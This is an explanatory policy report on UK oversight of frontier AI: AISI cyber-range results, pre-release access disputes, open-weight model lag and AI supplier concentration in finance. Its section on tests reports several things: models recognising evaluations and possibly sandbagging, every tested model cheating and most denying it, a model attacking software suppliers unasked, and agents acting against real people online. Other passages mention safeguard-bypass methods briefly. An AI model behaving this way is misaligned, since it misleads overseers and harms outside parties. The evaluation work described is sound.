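In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial ones.

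| Model | Range | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

### How much ten runs can show

The intervals in the last column are calculated from AISI's counts, assuming that a model has a fixed chance of finishing a run and that the runs are independent. The interval for three successes in ten runs is very wide, from about 7% to 65%. If the true chance were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

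The newer Mythos finished The Last Ones six times and the April version three times, out of 20 runs in total, which is weak evidence of improvement. A true success rate of 45% for both versions would fit both results. If the nine successes were divided between the versions by chance alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The case for improvement is stronger with Cooling Tower included, because the newer version finished that range and the April one did not. GPT-5.5 and the April Mythos had equal counts, but that does not show that they were equally good.

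For planning defences, the low end of the interval matters more than the ranking, because an attacker can try again. Ten attempts give roughly an even chance of at least one success at a 7% success rate, and a 97% chance at 30%. This assumes that nobody notices the failures and locks the attacker out, and nobody was monitoring the simulated network.

### Task length and its doubling time

A few runs on one network cannot reveal a trend, so AISI also tracks a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that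 length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date to estimate how quickly the time horizon doubles.

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first figure implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 per year, and the second about 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, models would reach about 45 minutes after a year on the slower trend and about 94 minutes on the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI said it could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

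The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is based on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Results from METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months, so two separate sets of tasks show a similar speed. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

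The larger problem is that the tests are becoming too easy to measure models' limits. The narrow suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token limit. When a model passes every task, the suite can't show whether its time horizon is 15 hours or 150. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

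AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the newest ones can do. It later found that raising the limits on computing changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the 4.7-month figure depends on the computing limit as well as on the models.

### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. The earlier ranges contained a planted weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many practices that security experts recommend. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

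AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run in the first round of testing, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. The exact confidence intervals for their success rates are 74–100% and 72–100% respectively, so on this range, unlike in the Mythos results, the successes are too consistent to put down to luck.

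GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

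AISI's difficulty is partly that new tests take months to build. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months it takes to build one range. Running a test can take only days, as when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

An error in the range's setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login details. AISI disclosed the error and says that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The error probably made the first stage easier, but nobody has measured by how much. It seems likely that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, in which case the error doesn't explain the gap between the models. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models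 and expects to test those of other companies.

### Targets without defenders

AISI's ranges lack defences found in real networks. In the April test, no staff were watching, the network had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

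Zero Energy partly addressed that objection because its machines had automated protection. It still had no security team to respond, and the testers had switched off one standard Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

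The objection is much weaker for organisations that have no such team. Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. A police force or council with old computers and few security staff may therefore be closer to the April range than to a well-run bank.

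Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers used models to look for configuration errors in their own research platform, a test of the same skill on a real system, for defence. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted incidents since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attacks used old weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper. So for now, defenders may learn more from the low cost of AISI's successful runs than from the models' skill in finding new routes.

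Sceptics also point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers add safeguards and monitoring to their models, so the lack of a catastrophe could mean either that the model is weak or that the safeguards work.

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, which is more than the public version will do on request. Testing this way is useful because safeguards can fail. In February 2026, AISI researchers published an automated method for getting past the strongest ones. A developer can also change its safeguards quickly without changing what the model can do. But to judge the risk to the public, a regulator also needs to know how well the safeguards hold. A separate AISI team works on safeguards,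 and the Zero Energy score does not include its findings.

AISI calls the December results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' ability, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could all raise the score. But the results don't set a minimum for the chance that an attack on a real company succeeds, because defenders could lower it.

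### Models that recognise a test, or cheat on it

A test is a poor guide if the model behaves differently while being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on their research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model could use such knowledge to hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*, though this doesn't mean that models do so. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

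Cheating is better documented than sandbagging. In July 2026 AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study cheated and that most would not admit it when the testers asked. Because cheating raises scores and sandbagging lowers them, knowing that models might do either does not tell AISI whether a given result is too high or too low. A completed range is probably harder to fake than a puzzle with one hidden answer, because the attack has to succeed at many steps. But the setup error in Zero Energy shows that a range can contain a shortcut its designers did not know about.

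AISI's main remedy is to read what the model did. A run can last for many hours and leave a record far too long for one person to check line by line, so the institute has built software to help. One tool, Transect, helps testers follow an agent's work, pick out what needs a closer look and check their interpretations against the record. AISI also tests models' conduct directly. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without being asked to, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A high score on a range shows that a model can attack when told to, but an organisation that has just given an agent access to its systems has more reason to care about what it does without being told.

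AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk tests after agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute now limits internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. The Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off, which was the responsible choice but may have slightly reduced the models' performance.

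### How long until anyone can download it

Mythos Preview and the Astra models run on computers their developers control. If one turns out to be dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. With an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are public, anyone can run a copy, remove the safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. The delay between a closed model and an open-weight one of similar ability is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

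AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested each open-weight model, found the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

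The upper end of the 4-to-7-month estimate is uncertain. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was about five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the range, though, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best cyber models even then, so its delay on that test was longer than seven months. AISI gives the ranges less weight in this comparison because it has few of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill. The estimate therefore applies to the best open-weight model, which is the one a capable attacker would choose.

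At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek got less far on each attempt, so the cheaper runs are not a full substitute, but low prices favour the patient attacker the NCSC describes. AISI did not buy directly from the developers, so actual costs may differ. The safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered its tests.

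In December, Haigh cited a delay of 4 to 6 months from AISI's reporting and said he expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so a delay of that length would put the match between January and March 2027. The delay might grow if the newest abilities are harder to copy, or shrink again as it did between 2025 and 2026. AISI had warned in July that its results could not show whether open-weight developers would reproduce the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

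Developers could try to make an open-weight model safer before release by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on models that work with proteins and found that the filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities. However, further training by someone with the relevant data might undo the effect. Hacking skill may be harder to filter out than biological knowledge, since much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

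### From a score to a regulator's decision

To decide whether to act on the April result that Mythos finished three of ten runs, a regulator would also need to know who can get the model, whether the safeguards hold, how the organisations it regulates would fare against the model, and how the public would be affected if one of them failed. The test does not provide this information, and AISI has acknowledged most of this. In a May post, it said that the evidence did not show how the abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems, and it described the purpose of the work as helping governments to prepare. The institute passes its findings to bodies such as the NCSC, which turn them into advice for businesses.

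A score also goes out of date quickly, because it applies to only one version of a model. Within about a month of the April result, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, that did better. AISI concluded that a large jump in ability does not always require a new release. A regulator's certificate based on the April test would have described a version that Anthropic had already improved on.

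There is also no agreed point at which a score should lead to action. Constantin reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI wrote that threshold and decides what happens when a model meets it, and UK law has no equivalent. AISI can therefore confirm that a company has applied its own rule correctly, but no British body can require the company to follow it.

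In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh responded by telling organisations that might come under attack to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they cannot monitor them. He admitted that none of this advice was new, but it is the part of the evidence that regulators can use most directly. The financial regulators can ask a bank how fast it repairs its systems and whether it has practised recovering from an attack, and they can act if the answers are poor. For the many organisations without such a regulator, the advice is voluntary.

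## Access to unreleased models by agreement

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on promises that companies made in 2023 and on later agreements whose terms are mostly private. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 1 September it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to a set of American organisations but did not give it to AISI.

### The promise at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The week before, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that AI companies had already given the UK "privileged access to their models". At the end of the summit he announced that a group of governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*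 (2023), he called the agreement a landmark but described its basis as "a series of principles". The agreement set no penalty for a company that later withheld a model.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the UK government to test models itself. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality. Some tests also require very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold. The second reason helps to explain why a company such as Anthropic would agree to be tested, since it can hire biologists but can't easily find out what the state knows about making a weapon.

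In May 2024, within seven months of the promise, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the reason. The committee had no documented refusal, and the secrecy around the testing made it hard for outsiders to establish whether any developer had refused.

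### What the agreements are known to cover

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters story from April. Eastern Eye also lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies AISI works with. The testing terms appear to be unpublished, so they have to be inferred from what AISI does. Ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents it as a deal about economic opportunities.

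AISI tests models both before and after release, as a minister told MPs in October 2025. The results of a pre-release test can come out after the model does. For example, AISI and its American counterpart published their joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it.

OpenAI let AISI run the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, so at least one developer gives the institute more access than paying customers get. AISI also tests safeguards by attacking them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and using a custom algorithm when it refused. Testers can do all of this through an interface to a model that stays on the developer's computers. There is no public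 sign that developers give AISI the trained parameters or the training data.

AISI publishes some evaluations, but the government doesn't say which models it has been refused access to. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing. Ministers prefer to cite a total, which is not very informative. It was "over 30 models" in October 2025 and the same in April 2026, after AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

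If refusals are kept secret and AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers cannot tell whether the developer refused access, the institute was busy, or the results were too sensitive to publish. A developer can therefore refuse with little harm to its reputation, although concern for reputation is the main reason to keep a voluntary promise.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The United States had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign users at short notice. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern. The order covered the company's own foreign staff in America. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched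 both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

AISI had tested both models by then. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing, although similar American bodies had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time that AISI had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing. UK officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift". The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

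On 7 September Narayan made a written statement to Parliament on recent AI incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He said AISI works with developers before they release models, and did not mention Mythos 5.1. On the same day Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about his committee's attempt to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne wrote that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and then received a date when MPs would be away.

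In a letter to Byrne that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). That statement gives no reason for the restriction. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its relationships let it test those that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That claim doesn't cover every frontier model, and without access to Mythos 5.1, AISI couldn't check whether it was one of those jumps.

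A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. Neither company nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters, whose story CNA published as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. Either the US had finished its own review of Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

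The request probably explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. So the US government had some say over who got the model at launch. A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but the UK government's public statement said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

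### What Narayan confirmed on 12 October

Narayan said at Imperial College London that AISI's scientists "are now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models ...", a Google model. Several outlets took this as the end of a ban. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had resumed, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called it a reversal of the White House's position.

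Narayan's words were more careful. He said that the government had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The government must have thought it could lose access, since it spent weeks trying to retain it. But by saying "retain", Narayan also avoided saying that AISI had lost any access, and according to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed a wider loss. The only loss on the official record is of access to Mythos 5.1.

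Naming Gemini 4 Argon did not settle the question either, because Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google makes Gemini. There is better evidence for OpenAI, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release. There is no public sign that AISI ever received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

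Staged releases also make the meaning of "before release" unclear. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave only a vetted group access, so AISI's tests may have come before the general release but after the first outside users had the model. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners. A promise to allow testing before public release may never apply to a model that is never sold to the public.

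### What a legal power can demand

The EU has legal powers over these companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or it suspects a risk on a European scale. To do so, it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

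Some UK regulators can also compel companies to cooperate. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require an online service to hand over information and to run tests or demonstrations of its systems. The ICO can carry out a compulsory audit of how a company handles personal data. Each regulator can use these powers only to carry out its own regulatory duties. Ofcom could ask how a chatbot service covered by the Act keeps illegal images away from its users, but probably not whether the underlying model can write ransomware.

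| | AISI | EU AI Office | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the developer chooses to send | Can demand them for models on the EU market | Can demand them from services under the Online Safety Act |
| Running the model | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Can request access for an evaluation | Can require tests of the service |
| Before release | Often, by agreement | No general right | No general right |
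| Maximum fine for refusing | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |

AISI's voluntary access compares better with the two legal regimes than one might expect, because AISI often gets models before release and neither regime gives a general right to that. It is also unclear whether the EU could have used its powers to obtain Mythos 5.1, since they apply to models placed on the EU market and Anthropic had offered this one only in the United States.

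### Whether Britain should rely on goodwill

Ministers have defended the voluntary arrangement mainly by separating AISI's job from regulation. In July 2025, Clark (2025) was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and answered, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use. Three months later, Lloyd (2025) was asked about binding regulatory functions and, in an answer also titled *AI Security Institute*, described the institute as committed to scientific research. This is the 2023 white paper's reasoning, and it deals just as poorly with dangers that come with the model itself.

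The practical arguments are stronger. Cooperation is faster than compulsion. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement. A company that receives a legal demand will send it to its lawyers first. Testers also need the developer's engineers to switch safeguards off or explain odd results, and a company under compulsion could give only the minimum help. De Zoete's case depends on developers trusting testers enough to help willingly. AISI's staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google, can probably earn that trust more easily than inspectors could.

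AISI can offer the companies a thorough outside test, and few other organisations could do it better. Its American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But if every American model must first go through a US review by a much smaller body, AISI may get the models too late for its tests to be useful.

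Opponents of the arrangement argue that a company can withdraw its cooperation when a test matters most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps in UK safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, similarly told ITPro that the measures Narayan announced in October contained "no obligation on AI developers".

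Neither camp has a good answer to what happened in September. If the reports are right, Anthropic was following its own government's wishes, and a British access law would have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments, one of which can shut off its models within hours. The UK's main threat would be to keep the company's products out of the British market. That could sway a developer with many British customers, but carrying it out would also hurt the hospitals and banks that use the model. In a white paper for the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski think it all but impossible for Britain to compete directly with American and Chinese developers, and look for more modest ways to keep some freedom of action. A legal right of access is perhaps one of these. It would work on a developer that is merely reluctant, and it would oblige a company to put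 any refusal in writing, which MPs could not get in 2024.

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI to hold any such power, so that AISI's scientists can keep their working relationships. This might not reassure developers much, because AISI already talks to regulators. A minister has told a parliamentary committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom so that Ofcom can use its powers earlier in a product's life. A company would have to assume that anything it showed AISI's testers could reach a regulator able to fine it.

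## Banks, insurers and their reliance on a few model suppliers

Financial regulators depend less on voluntary cooperation than AISI does, because banks need their permission to operate and they can demand records, question managers and order changes. Since July 2026 they have also overseen some of the technology companies that banks buy from. They are therefore better placed than other British regulators to trace a foundation model from its developer to a customer. Oversight is still difficult because banks and insurers rely on a few suppliers that know far more about their models than the buyers do.

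### How the authorities keep watch

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervise individual firms, while the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for weaknesses across the financial system and reports twice a year. None of them has a separate rulebook for AI, so they apply their existing rules whatever technology a firm uses. They learn about AI through ordinary supervision, a survey every two years or so, and the AI Consortium. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe the consortium as a platform for public and private bodies to discuss AI, and state that members' views are not Bank policy. In April 2026 the Bank and the PRA promised to report annually on their AI work, according to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (2026).

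The FCA sees some products early because firms apply to test them in its AI Lab and its "supercharged sandbox". Applications rose by roughly 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by AI agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

On 13 October 2026 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial policy, that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI. But he pointed to a gap in financial regulation, which does not cover tools that give general information rather than recommendations tailored to one person. Someone who asks a general chatbot how pensions work may act on the answer as readily as on paid advice. Rathi thought the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, but said this was a question for Parliament and society as well as the FCA.

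### What 196 firms reported

The best public evidence on firms' use of AI is the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings come from them. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the questions have changed since 2024, so the figures describe the firms that took part and are a rough guide to trends. The 2024 figures in the table come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

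| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems supplied by third parties | About 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers' share of reported supplier relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model suppliers' share of reported supplier relationships | 44% | 54% |

The 54% in the last row is the top three companies' share of supplier relationships, not of the models used in British finance. A bank that uses one supplier for a trial and another for all its customer service counts once for each, so the share of work that depends on the top three could be higher or lower. The summaries of the survey don't name the three companies, but Cambridge Judge Business School's worldwide *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These add up to well over 100%, so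 many firms use more than one developer. Using several helps only if a firm can move its work between them, and Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud supplier.

Financial firms rely on third parties most for their most important AI systems. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the most serious consequences if they go wrong. Officials used to be reassured that firms mostly used AI for less important work. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that firms had classed roughly 70% of their AI workloads as low-impact.

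Firms also understand third-party AI less well than AI they build themselves. For their own AI, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party AI. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Controls were stronger before a system went live than afterwards, which is a weakness when the supplier can change the product at any time.

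Firms have been more cautious with AI agents. Of the full-survey respondents, 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### When many firms make the same mistake

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in a paper on AI that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. For example, if ten lenders use a model that underestimates the risk of lending to small builders, all ten will charge too little interest and make losses when building slows. None of them would discover the error by comparing itself with the others, because they would all have made it.

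An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared supplier changes the risk. Suppose ten banks each use a different, unrelated model, and each model has a 5% chance in a given year of an update that causes serious errors. The chance that at least five banks are affected in the same year is roughly one in 16,000. If all ten banks use one of these models, the chance that all of them are affected in the same year is one in 20. In both cases, an average of half a bank is affected each year.

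A large supplier may well be more reliable than a bank's own engineers, which is the best argument for sharing one. If the shared model has only a 1% chance of a bad year, each bank's risk is a fifth of what it was, and the bank would be right to switch. Yet the chance that all ten banks fail together is one in 100, still far higher than with separate models. Each bank's sensible decision can therefore make the system more fragile, so a regulator can't leave the matter to the banks. Real banks fall somewhere between having separate models and sharing one completely, since they give the same model different instructions, data and tasks. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the European Central Bank's finding that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different purposes.

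In its November assessment the FPC also warned that AI agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent does what its owner intended. For example, if thousands of customers tell their agents to keep their savings safe, one bad news story could prompt the agents to withdraw money from the same bank within minutes, and the bank might run short of cash. The committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system, so this risk is a forecast. The Bank is studying it with the Bank for International Settlements through Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

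The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, counted these concerns among the main changes since July. It pointed to the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models, and said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups. It concluded that these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability", and that common technologies and suppliers were tying firms more closely together.

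About a week later, an expert panel of the Bank, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft staff, published its own report on concentration. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*, the panel did not think concentration was unique to AI, but it expected firms to adopt AI faster than they become able to replace its suppliers. The panel also asked for more transparency.

### A bank's assistant after a silent update

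Suppose a British bank builds a customer assistant on an American developer's model to answer questions about overdrafts and missed loan payments. Before launch, the bank tests it on 1,000 old questions and finds that 1% of the answers are wrong. The developer later replaces the model without telling the bank, and the error rate rises to 3%. Most of the new errors are failures to tell people in difficulty that they can ask for lower payments. The service stays online, and few customers complain because they don't know the assistant left anything out.

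The bank may not notice the change for some time. If staff check 100 random conversations a week and raise the alarm when they find three or more errors, they have about a 58% chance of catching it in any one week, and they will raise a false alarm in about 8% of weeks when nothing has changed. Running the original 1,000 questions again every night would work much better, because the number of errors would rise from about 10 to about 30. A bank that tested its assistant only before launch would not be running either check.

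Every senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If her area breaks the rules and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can fine or ban her. No post is reserved for AI, so responsibility for the assistant would probably fall to the head of operations or of retail banking. Nobody at its American developer has a comparable personal duty. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises. The FCA expects senior managers to understand the AI risks in their own areas and get expert help where they need it. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so nobody had a clear route for raising problems. In the example, the FCA would ask whether the manager knew that the developer could change the model, and what she had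 done about it. She could defend herself by showing that she had arranged nightly tests and switched the assistant off when they failed.

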